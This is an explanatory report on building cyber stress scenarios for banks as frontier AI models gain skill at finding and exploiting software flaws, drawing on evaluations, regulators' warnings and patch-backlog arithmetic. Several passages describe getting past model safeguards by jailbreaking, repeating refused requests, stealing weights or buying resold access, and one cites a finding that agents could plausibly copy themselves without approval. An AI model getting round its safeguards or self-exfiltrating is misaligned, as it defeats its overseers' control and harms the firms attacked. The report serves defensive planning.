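# Designing cyber stress scenarios for sudden AI capability gains of unknown timing and size

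## Background: operational risk, software vulnerabilities and the AI models of 2026

A cyber stress scenario describes a series of events, such as an attack that stops a bank's payments for several days, so that an organisation can test how well it would cope. In 2026 central banks and other financial authorities began writing scenarios with a new cause, a sudden gain in the ability of AI models to find and exploit software flaws. This work is part of managing operational risk, the risk of loss or disruption from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events.

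Operational risk includes both attacks, such as a theft by hackers, and accidents, such as a clerk sending the same payment twice or a fire in a data centre. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, cites estimates in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that the failure cost the Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. The ESRB uses the example to argue that a faulty change to widely used software can do as much damage as an attack, and that AI is about to make such changes far more frequent.

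### Flaws, exploits and repairs

To a security engineer, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Central bankers often use the word more broadly. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* uses it for the "weaknesses and dependencies" that a shock can expose, which include a bank's reliance on one cloud supplier as well as a mistake in its code. When many organisations rely on the same supplier, component or service, that reliance is more plainly called a shared dependency.

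To do harm with a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is a working means of using it. Writing one has traditionally taken skilled people a lot of time. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw. If the software's maker does not know about the flaw, no patch exists. Security specialists call such a flaw a "zero-day" because the maker has had zero days to work on it. An organisation then has to rely on other defences, such as limiting who can reach the system, watching for odd behaviour and keeping clean backups.

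The ESRB describes it as standard, though not compulsory, for well-meaning researchers who find a software flaw to report it privately to the maker. They then withhold the details while the maker writes and distributes a patch, often for as long as 90 days when the flaw is severe. This arrangement works only while nobody else finds the same flaw, and criminals do not follow it. Releasing the patch also increases the risk for everyone who has not yet installed it, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to work out what was repaired.

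In a hypothetical case, a researcher reports a flaw in a file-transfer program on 1 March. The maker ships a patch on 10 May, and the researcher publishes the details on 30 May, 90 days after reporting the flaw. A bank that installs the patch on 31 May has been exposed for three weeks to anyone who studied the patch. That delay was tolerable when an exploit took a month to write, but the ESRB reports that current AI models can shrink the whole sequence to less than a day.

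A competent bank can need three weeks to install a patch because installation comes near the end of a longer process called remediation. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) sets out the steps. Staff have to rule out false alarms, judge how much the flaw matters, trace which systems and services contain it and give the job to the right team. That team then has to fix the flaw, test the change and deploy it without breaking anything that customers are using. Old technology and large numbers of outside components slow this down, as does financial regulation, which requires structured testing before a change goes live. An organisation's backlog is the set of known vulnerabilities it has not yet remediated, and it grows whenever flaws come to light faster than teams can remediate them.

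AI can speed up both attack and defence. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), which the Bank for International Settlements published in September, says that the same models that find critical flaws and build exploits also help defenders find flaws and respond to incidents faster. But defenders have more steps to complete, and several of them have to wait for people, suppliers or a weekend when systems are less busy.

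### Scenario, forecast and stress test

Suppose a city wants to know whether its underground railway would flood. A weather forecast gives the chance of heavy rain on Thursday, and the forecaster's accuracy can be checked over many Thursdays. A scenario describes a storm without claiming that it will happen, such as 100 millimetres of rain in two hours while one pump is out for maintenance. A stress test applies that storm to the drainage system, on paper or in a drill, and measures whether the tunnels stay usable. A dry summer afterwards would not show that the test was mistaken, and the city would learn nothing about the weather by passing it.

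The ESRB attached three scenarios to its July paper "without any implied likelihood" and warned readers not to treat them as predictions or a complete list. The Bank of England described the three scenarios it published that month as indicative. A stress test needs measurements as well as a narrative. In the Bank's cyber stress tests, participating firms have supplied data and attended workshops on how they would respond, and the Bank has then analysed with them the effects on operations, finances and confidence.

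People still treat scenarios as forecasts. A board that sees a frightening scenario will ask how likely it is, which is a fair question when money is at stake, but a scenario does not provide a probability. Forecasts can help separate events worth preparing for from those that are barely possible, but they have been a weak guide to AI and cyber attack. The Bank of England noted in July that progress had been faster than many experts expected, and that recent models had exceeded earlier projections.

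### The official warnings of 2026

In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a restricted set of users. The model had a marked ability to find and exploit software flaws. The ESRB describes this release scheme, Project Glasswing, and a similar one at OpenAI called Daybreak. Selected technology firms, security companies, financial institutions and governments could use the models to find and repair flaws in critical software, but the general public could not.

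According to the ESRB, the developers had trained the models to write good code, and the models became skilled at breaking code as an unintended result. The ESRB therefore expected models of similar or greater ability in the near future. Defenders' access to the models was also unreliable. It went first mainly to institutions in the United States and later to some in the EU, but as of July Anthropic had suspended it, citing US export controls. A European bank whose defence plan relied on access to the best available model would have had to revise the plan.

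In May the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, issued a joint statement. They judged that the cyber abilities of the most capable models, which officials call frontier AI, already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner, at higher speed and lower cost. The statement created no new obligations. The authorities asked firms to do familiar things better: make sure that boards understand the threat, repair flaws faster, know which outside software they run, limit access and recover quickly. They also suggested that firms check their insurance. In June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that these abilities were developing over months, not years.

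The Bank of England's report, the ESRB's paper and a warning from the European Central Bank all appeared in July. The Bank of England told firms to plan for a lasting increase in the volume of software flaws and the pace of patching. The ESRB went further, describing a structural increase in risk for which no fully effective mitigation framework existed.

The Bank and the ESRB also differed on whether attackers or defenders stand to gain more. The Bank left the question open, saying the answer depends on how events unfold, and defenders stay ahead in one of its scenarios. The ESRB expected a "decisive" advantage for attackers in the short to medium term, with defenders benefiting more in the long run. It acknowledged that data on real-world use were limited, so "decisive" is best read as a reasonable judgement about how slowly defenders can move, given their testing rules, suppliers and old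 systems, rather than as a count of successful attacks. A planner should want scenarios that work under either view.

At the end of August, Andrew Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that frontier AI might alter the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk. Bailey is Governor of the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The FSB (2026) presented cyber risk as the most immediate concern raised by the new models, and relayed Bailey's call for governments to support safe release and deployment as a priority. Bailey also wanted firms to be able to rebuild critical systems on empty machines, or "bare metal", and to prepare for disruption that hits several firms or a shared technology at once, according to the letter as quoted in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm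 Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026).

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November described further growth in AI capability since July, notably in agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, and in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It also cited recent incidents in which developers had trouble controlling agents. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. In October an industry group rehearsed the failure of a global cloud provider. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank planned a December exercise on how authorities would work together during simultaneous incidents, and will include a frontier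 AI scenario in its 2027 operational resilience stress test.

Over those seven months, the emphasis had shifted from each firm's own defences, the subject of the May statement, to many firms being in trouble at the same time. The autumn exercises dealt with that situation, which no firm can test alone.

### What planners do not know

Before 2000, organisations had to repair software that stored years as two digits. The job was enormous, but they knew what the fault was and when it would take effect. Planners facing AI-enabled attacks know neither the fault nor the date. Strong AI capability already exists, and nobody can say when the next gain will come, how large it will be or how soon attackers will have it.

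A capability shock is a gain in AI cyber ability that is large compared with what defenders can adapt to in the same time. The definition is deliberately relative, because the same release can be a shock to one firm and not to another. Suppose a new model doubles the number of serious flaws found each month. A large bank with automated testing might absorb the extra work within a few weeks, while an insurer with two engineers and an unhelpful supplier might never catch up. A firm therefore cannot judge from the model's ability alone whether a release will be a shock to it.

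Diffusion, the spread of a capability from its developer to other users, is a separate source of uncertainty. Defenders got access first in April, but they may not always. In its July report, the Bank of England said attackers could obtain a restricted model's abilities by getting round its safeguards, abusing a trusted customer's account or stealing the model itself. Falling prices and open-weight models of similar strength would widen access without any theft. The Bank concluded that restrictions were more likely to delay misuse than to prevent it, so defenders have a head start of unknown length.

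The Bank added a third uncertainty, the speed at which firms adapt. Firms partly control this, unlike the date when a developer finishes training a model. A bank can, for example, retire an unsupported system or practise rebuilding its payments platform until the rebuild takes one day instead of four.

Past losses are less useful here than for most operational risks. The ESRB observes that financial stability has relied on attacks rarely succeeding and rarely overlapping, and on advanced, coordinated attacks being expensive. Loss records come from that period, so if AI makes such attacks cheap, a bank that extrapolates from its own history will wrongly assume they are still expensive. In a scenario, the bank can drop that assumption and test how long it could keep paying wages and settling trades without its main system, and whether that is longer than its customers could bear. It can do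 this without knowing when the cause of the outage will arise.

### Why finance supplies most of the examples

Financial firms have been rehearsing cyber attacks for longer, and more openly, than most. Since 2013, UK authorities have built up a framework that includes CBEST and CORST. In CBEST, testers imitate real attackers using intelligence about them. CORST is the cyber and operational resilience stress test that will use the 2027 scenario. Banks are obvious targets because they have money to steal and provide services that people use every day. They also depend on one another, so supervisors have a reason to look at the whole system as well as at each firm. In the Bank of England's survey for the first half of 2026, which it ran before the latest models were announced, 82% of respondents put cyber attack among their top five risks to the UK financial system. The Bank has also shared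 test materials with firms that did not take part in its exercises, so outsiders have something to copy.

The methods also apply outside finance, where other organisations run essential services on software they did not write. Energy and telecoms companies do this, and finance depends on both, so the Bank of England treats their resilience as a matter of financial stability. A hospital can follow the same steps, replacing payments with admissions, test results and the dispensing of drugs. The harm differs, because a bank can often correct a late payment and compensate the customer, but a hospital cannot do the same for a missed dose. An electricity operator may also be unable to switch off control equipment to patch it. Each organisation would have to set its own limits on disruption and include in the scenario the manual procedures its staff would actually fall back on.

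## The size of a capability shock: what is measured and what is not

A capability shock is relative to defence, so its size depends on how quickly firms adapt and how quickly attackers get the new ability, as well as on the model itself. If a bank takes nine months to adapt and attackers take six to get the model, the bank is exposed for three months. If someone leaks the same model in its first week, the bank is exposed for almost nine months.

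The ability has several parts. An attacker has to find a flaw, write an exploit for it, work through the long series of steps from one machine to the valuable one, and stay hidden throughout. Each attempt also costs money. A new model can be much better on some of these counts and no better on others.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. Average success at running an attack from start to finish rose from 27% to 59%. The exploitation score rose from 85% to 100%, while the score for evasion, or avoiding detection, rose only from 51% to 52%.

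An average of these scores would mislead most banks that used it. A bank that relies on a good monitoring team is mainly concerned with evasion, where almost nothing changed. The newer model got the maximum score on exploitation, which matters to a bank with an old server that nobody patches or monitors.

The cost of an attack determines how many attackers can try it, and how often. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model used them to build working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, which a criminal group that could never have paid a specialist for a month can afford.

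### Measuring by length of task

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures cyber ability in two ways, and the Bank of England uses both. One measure is a time horizon, the length of cyber task that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, based on how long the task takes a human expert. AISI gives models self-contained tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works or breaking into a web application. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would have an 80% chance of completing a task that takes an expert 16 minutes.

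From late 2024 to February 2026 this horizon doubled about every 4.7 months, faster than AISI had estimated the previous November. At that rate it grows nearly sixfold in a year. Estimates based on other sets of tasks are similar. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software tests of METR, a research non-profit. Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for cyber tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

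In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed well above the trend, but AISI's tasks are too short to show by how much. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so any precise figure for the size of the jump is unreliable.

AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per task so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Attackers can use more tokens, so the published horizons understate what they could do.

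A horizon in human hours measures how long a task would take a person, so it shouldn't be used as the duration of an AI attack. The Bank of England cites an AISI reverse-engineering challenge that GPT-5.5 finished in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, against about 12 hours for a human expert. A scenario that allowed 12 hours for that task would give defenders about 70 times too long.

### Measuring by simulated intrusion

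AISI's other measure is how far a model gets through a simulated company network, called a cyber range. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to map it, steal passwords and move from machine to machine to take data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that testers group the steps into nine milestones, so a model that fails partway still earns a score.

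In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version finished the same range in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control equipment that the earlier version had failed to complete, in three of ten attempts.

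AISI then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research zones, a dedicated machine for administrators and automated protection on its computers. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted route. Starting without login details, a model had to recover the stored, scrambled password of the research zone's chief administrator.

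AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed; an unrelated fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. The medians in the technical report were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

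Both Astra models have a perfect completion rate, but the newer one finished in little more than a third of the time and at well under half the cost. The completion rate alone does not show that improvement. Twelve successes in twelve attempts also leave the true success rate uncertain, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would get the same result about one time in twenty.

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what the public could do with them. Some conditions helped the models. A configuration mistake let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so in effect they started with a foothold. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent patches. The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users,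 which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

However, the models had no internet access and no human help. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve on it. Thesis9 reports that in the range's next version, AISI plans to start some runs from outside the network and others from a foothold within it, which should show how much the configuration mistake mattered.

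### The missing defenders

Neither network had active defenders. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no security team watched for intruders and no person or AI system responded to alerts. In The Last Ones, setting off alarms carried no penalty. It is therefore unknown whether these models could escape notice on a live network, keep their access once someone started looking, or do serious damage before defenders cut them off.

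The absence of live defenders also affects the cost figures. If nobody is watching, an attacker can keep trying, and the average cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it works. Suppose a bank's defences cut a model's success rate to one in 50. At $168 an attempt, a break-in would still cost only $8,400 on average. But against live defenders, each failure might raise an alarm, and after the first alarm the bank could close the route, change the passwords or disconnect the affected machines. Good monitoring can therefore stop a cheap attack without raising the cost of each attempt.

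There is little evidence on whether models can stay hidden. The Bank of England cites METR's finding in May that AI agents inside the leading developers plausibly had the means to install or copy themselves without approval, but could not do so robustly. METR was not testing attacks on companies, so the Bank drew only the general conclusion that the models still struggled to work reliably and covertly in demanding conditions. Irregular's evasion score for a much newer model was nearly unchanged, which suggests the same.

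A planner can deal with this gap by running the scenario twice, once with the monitoring team spotting the intruder within an hour and once with nobody noticing until payments stop. The Zero Energy timings give a rough timeline for the exercise. A team that reviews its alerts once a day would often find an intruder only after a 15-hour run had finished, but a team working round the clock would have time to act if the intrusion raised an alert.

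### Capability, spread and adaptation

The Bank of England says the balance between attackers and defenders depends on at least three variables: whether AI gains further offensive capability, how fast that capability spreads to attackers, and how quickly firms adapt. Its three July scenarios combine these differently. In the best case, AI's offensive capability does not grow rapidly, existing capability does not spread quickly, and firms adapt fast enough to keep their backlogs roughly stable. In the worst case, all three variables favour attackers. In the middle scenario, the models improve but still cannot reliably attack well-defended targets on their own. Large firms cope, but problems arise through smaller suppliers and other shared dependencies.

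A planner should treat the three variables as correlated. A large capability gain gives firms more flaws to repair, which makes it harder for them to adapt in time. It also makes a model more valuable to steal, so more people will try.

The kind of improvement matters as well as the amount. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee in July, Bailey (2026) pointed out that some gains help attackers more and others help defenders more. If a bank's slowest step is testing patches, a model that writes better exploits makes the bank less secure, while a model that tests patches faster makes it more secure. Both models might show the same gain on a general measure of coding skill.

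Defenders also have less freedom than attackers to use new AI capabilities. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports this argument from Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, who expected attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep pace. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes someone else's server, but a bank that lets an agent change its payments system must answer to customers and supervisors for any outage.

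### How the ability reaches attackers

The fastest way for attackers to get a new capability is through stolen or leaked model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They could have the full capability within days and run it without the developer's monitoring. Estimates of the usual delay don't help in that case, so a leak belongs in a scenario as an assumption.

Attackers can also open an ordinary account and try to talk a model out of its refusals, or "jailbreak" it. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at the higher rate, ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and monitors them more closely, so a persistent attacker might lose the account first. Some attackers buy access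 from illegal resellers instead. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (November 2026) reports that the NCSC named these resellers and cheap open models as reasons AI-assisted attacks had become less costly.

The cost of running a cyberattack varies widely between models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token run on a cyber range at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. DeepSeek did not get as far into the network, but an attacker could run it against about 70 companies for the price of one Opus run.

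Nobody can withdraw access to an open-weight model once its developer has published the weights. Anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the test tasks, AISI overcame the refusals simply by repeating the requests a few times.

Researchers measure how far open models trail closed ones by taking an open model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. In July AISI found a gap of four months on short cyber tasks and a little under seven on its ranges, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October the research group Epoch AI put the cyber gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a shorter lag in general ability, 93 days for the Chinese model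 Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The most recent cyber result for the same model, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), compares it with a closed model that Anthropic released in June. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones, but neither model completed AISI's hardest range. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while openly available models had become more capable.

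Four to seven months is a fair working range for a cyber scenario, and the general figure of three months makes a reasonable harsher variant. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the working range would put an open-weight equivalent between mid-March and mid-June 2027. This extrapolates from past gaps and could easily be wrong. Attackers also do not need a model that equals the best, since GLM 5.3 trailed the leading closed models when it wrote those Firefox exploits.

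### Restrictions on access

Restricting access to AI models slows the spread of new capabilities to attackers, but it also determines which defenders get them first. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber help and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users in its Daybreak programme. Bailey supported some restriction as an important part of managing the risk, and called for more international cooperation because the financial system crosses borders.

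Export controls can cut off a defender's access entirely, as they did with Anthropic's suspension of access to Mythos Preview, which was in force in July. These rules can tighten or loosen at short notice, so a bank outside the United States should confirm with the developer what it may currently use. The controls restrict law-abiding customers much more than criminals, who can use a stolen account or an open-weight model. A scenario should therefore set defenders' and attackers' access separately. In a demanding version, the bank would lose its best model in the same week that attackers acquire an equivalent.

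### A jump or a steep trend?

It is hard to tell whether Mythos Preview was a capability shock. It may have been a real break from earlier progress, or it may have continued an already rapid trend and looked like a break because Anthropic revealed it on a single day.

The spring results are evidence of a jump in capability. Two models performed far above the trend that had fitted progress since late 2024, and no earlier model had finished The Last Ones. AISI counts these gains among the largest it has seen since it began testing.

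But long tasks can make steady progress look sudden. If a model has to get 32 steps right in a row and has the same chance *p* of success at each, its chance of finishing is *p*³². At 90% per step it finishes about 3% of the time, at 96% about 27%, and at 98% about 52%. This formula is a rough simplification, since real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry some of them. Still, AISI's step counts show the same pattern. The average rose from 16 steps to 22, a sizeable but not astonishing gain, while completions rose from none to three in ten. The later version of Mythos Preview then doubled the completion rate without a new product launch.

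In the spring, AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. Later results make an isolated break unlikely. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer", but models beat it the first time AISI used it. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index of general ability. A series of separate jumps would produce much the same record as a faster trend, and *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026) uses the language of jumps. If the jumps keep coming every few months, the difference matters little to a defender.

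Whether Mythos Preview was a shock to a particular bank depends on how quickly that bank could adapt. By November, anyone could download a model that matched the best closed models of June. A bank that had adapted within six months of April was ready before then, but one that needed a year was not. A leak could still have caught even the faster bank unprepared.

A planner can express the size of a jump in months. If the doubling time is 4.7 months, a model whose horizon is four times the trend value arrives two doublings, or 9.4 months, early. On the trend reading, models would have reached that level anyway, and the bank has lost about nine months of expected preparation time.

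In a scenario based on a single jump, the demands on the bank rise once and then level off. The bank may be able to cope with overtime, borrowed engineers and a freeze on other projects, and the exercise can end when the backlog is back to normal. On a steep trend, the demands keep rising. If a bank takes nine months to reach the standard it set itself in April, and the 4.7-month doubling continues, the horizon will have grown almost fourfold by then. Staff cannot work overtime for that long, so the scenario has to test permanent changes such as automated testing and the retirement of old systems.

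The starting conditions should differ too. A jump scenario can begin with a well-run bank on a quiet day. A trend scenario should begin with tired staff, an above-normal backlog and only half of last quarter's patches installed, and then add a new model. The trend scenario is closer to what happened in 2026, and a planner with time for only one should choose it.

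## How faster vulnerability discovery leads to disrupted services

After someone finds a software flaw, bank services can be disrupted in four ways. An attacker may use the flaw before anyone repairs it. An attacker may also study the patch and target banks that have not installed it. A bank may install the patch too hastily and break its own systems. Or a supplier that many banks share may be affected, so that they all lose service together. A scenario has to specify which of these routes it tests, because a defence against one can make another worse. For instance, a bank that cuts testing time to install a patch sooner is more likely to cause its own outage.

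### How many flaws are coming to light

The most detailed count comes from Anthropic, which used its model Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read and reuse the code of such projects, and volunteers often maintain it. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by 22 May 2026 the model had found 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws but rated only 1,094 high or critical.

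Someone then has to tell the maintainers, who have to write a patch, and the number of flaws falls steeply at each stage. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relayed a figure of 1,596 flaws disclosed across 281 projects by 22 May. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the number fixed at 97. Anthropic's updated dashboard (2026) shows that it had disclosed flaws in 680 projects by 2 November.

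| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Disclosed, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Commercial software makers report similar surges. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and that more than 100 people contributed code. The security company Palo Alto Networks usually publishes fewer than five catalogue entries a month for flaws in its own products. In May it published 26, covering 75 separate issues. Its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes most of these issues to AI scans of more than 130 products.

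Microsoft's surge came later. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026), a technology firm's tally of Microsoft's data, counted 845 flaws from January to June and 4,707 from July to November. The total of 5,552 is 4.7 times the figure for the same months of 2025. Krebs's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many.

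Adding these figures together would be a mistake because they count different things. The usual unit is the CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws, but one entry can cover many bugs. Mozilla put 316 Firefox bugs under three CVEs in one release.

A bank estimating its incoming patching work should count the changes it will have to test and deploy rather than the headline number of flaws. A single cumulative Windows update installs every fix in the month's release, so fixing 1,400 flaws can require only one change. But KBY Technologies points out that companies patch products such as SharePoint, Exchange and SQL Server separately, and someone has to decide which to patch first.

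### What happens to the backlog

The size of the backlog follows from simple arithmetic:

*change in backlog = inflow − repair capacity*

Inflow is the number of new flaws that reach the organisation each month, and repair capacity is the number it can repair each month. Suppose a bank receives 200 flaws a month and can repair 220, so it has no backlog. A new model then raises inflow to 1,000 a month for three months. The backlog grows by 780 a month, which leaves 2,340 flaws unrepaired when inflow returns to 200. With only 20 repairs a month to spare, the bank takes 117 months, or almost ten years, to clear the backlog. If it raises its capacity to 400 once the surge is over, the backlog shrinks by 200 a month and clears in about 12 months.

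Recovery depends on the margin between capacity and normal inflow. Raising capacity by 82%, from 220 to 400, makes the margin ten times as large and cuts the time needed to clear the backlog by 90%. If exhausted engineers resign and capacity drops by 10%, to 198, the bank never clears the backlog. Early action also helps. Had capacity been 400 from the first day of the surge, the backlog would have peaked at 1,800 and taken nine months to clear.

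The example optimistically assumes that inflow returns to normal. Microsoft's surge had already lasted five months by November. If the bank's inflow stayed at 1,000 a month, its backlog would grow by 600 a month even with a capacity of 400.

The rate of discovery may eventually fall. Mozilla's fixes included bugs that were 15 and 20 years old, so the models are partly working through a backlog of old mistakes, which could run out. But Palo Alto Networks began rescanning its products as soon as the first scan ended, and a better model may find flaws that the last one missed. A planner should test both a temporary surge and a lasting one.

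Anthropic's figures allow a rough check of the equation against real events. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers each month received about 650 reports and patched about 100. At that pace they would need nearly four years to deal with the 4,458 outstanding reports, even if Anthropic sent no more.

Some of those reports are false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an independent check. The patch count is also unreliable. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches in September while its detailed ledger showed 202. Still, even if the November patch count were doubled, more than 3,800 reports would remain outstanding.

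Human labor limits how quickly flaws get patched. In May, Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Two weeks is reasonable for one flaw, but at that pace a volunteer who gets 30 reports at once and works through them one at a time will need more than a year.

AI can increase the capacity to fix vulnerabilities as well as the number discovered. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they didn't have to coordinate with anyone else. A bank could hope for a similar gain on software it writes itself, but it has to wait for the supplier to fix software it buys.

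### Most flaws never matter

Some flaws are more dangerous than others, but the model has so far treated them all as equally dangerous. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti, quoted by Krebs, says about 95,000 flaws received CVEs in 2026 up to early November. In the same period, the US cyber security agency, CISA, added 217 flaws to its list of those that attackers have used.

CISA's list of exploited flaws has strict criteria, and some flaws on it are old. The security company VulnCheck keeps a broader list, which grew by 495 in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number of CVEs published. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that published CVEs rose 45% from the previous six months, while exploited flaws rose only 10%. Attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find (1.3%), so these were no more likely to be exploited than the rest. Microsoft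 labelled 21 of its own flaws as exploited from January to November, compared with 23 in the same period a year earlier.

At the 1.4% rate, 42 of the 3,000 flaws that arrive at the example bank during the surge will turn out to be dangerous. After three months, the bank has a backlog of 2,340 flaws, whatever order it repairs them in. That backlog includes about 33 of the dangerous flaws if the bank repairs in random order, but about four if it can identify nine in ten of them and repair those first.

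The bank has plenty of engineers for the urgent repairs. It can repair 220 of the 1,000 flaws that arrive each month, so it would run short only if more than 22% were urgent. But it struggles to tell which flaws are urgent. If checking a flaw takes a tenth as much work as repairing it, checking all 1,000 takes as much work as 100 repairs, which leaves capacity for 120.

A bank cannot rely on severity ratings alone to decide which flaws to patch first. In Microsoft's November release, the only flaw that attackers were already using was an Outlook bug with a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, according to *Microsoft's Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026). A bank patching strictly in order of severity would have patched the 63 flaws that Microsoft rated critical before that one.

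Another problem is that AI can rate flaws as more severe than software maintainers do. In his September analysis of Anthropic's ledger, Garrity compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

Exposure is a better guide to which flaws attackers will exploit. Of the 43 newly exploited serious flaws that the security company Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026, 34 could be exploited without a login or any action by a user (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Goettl found that 44% of the year's exploited flaws were in internet-facing devices or in tools for managing and reaching computers remotely. Microsoft's *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) recommends ranking flaws by how likely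 attackers are to use them, how exposed the system is and how far the damage could spread.

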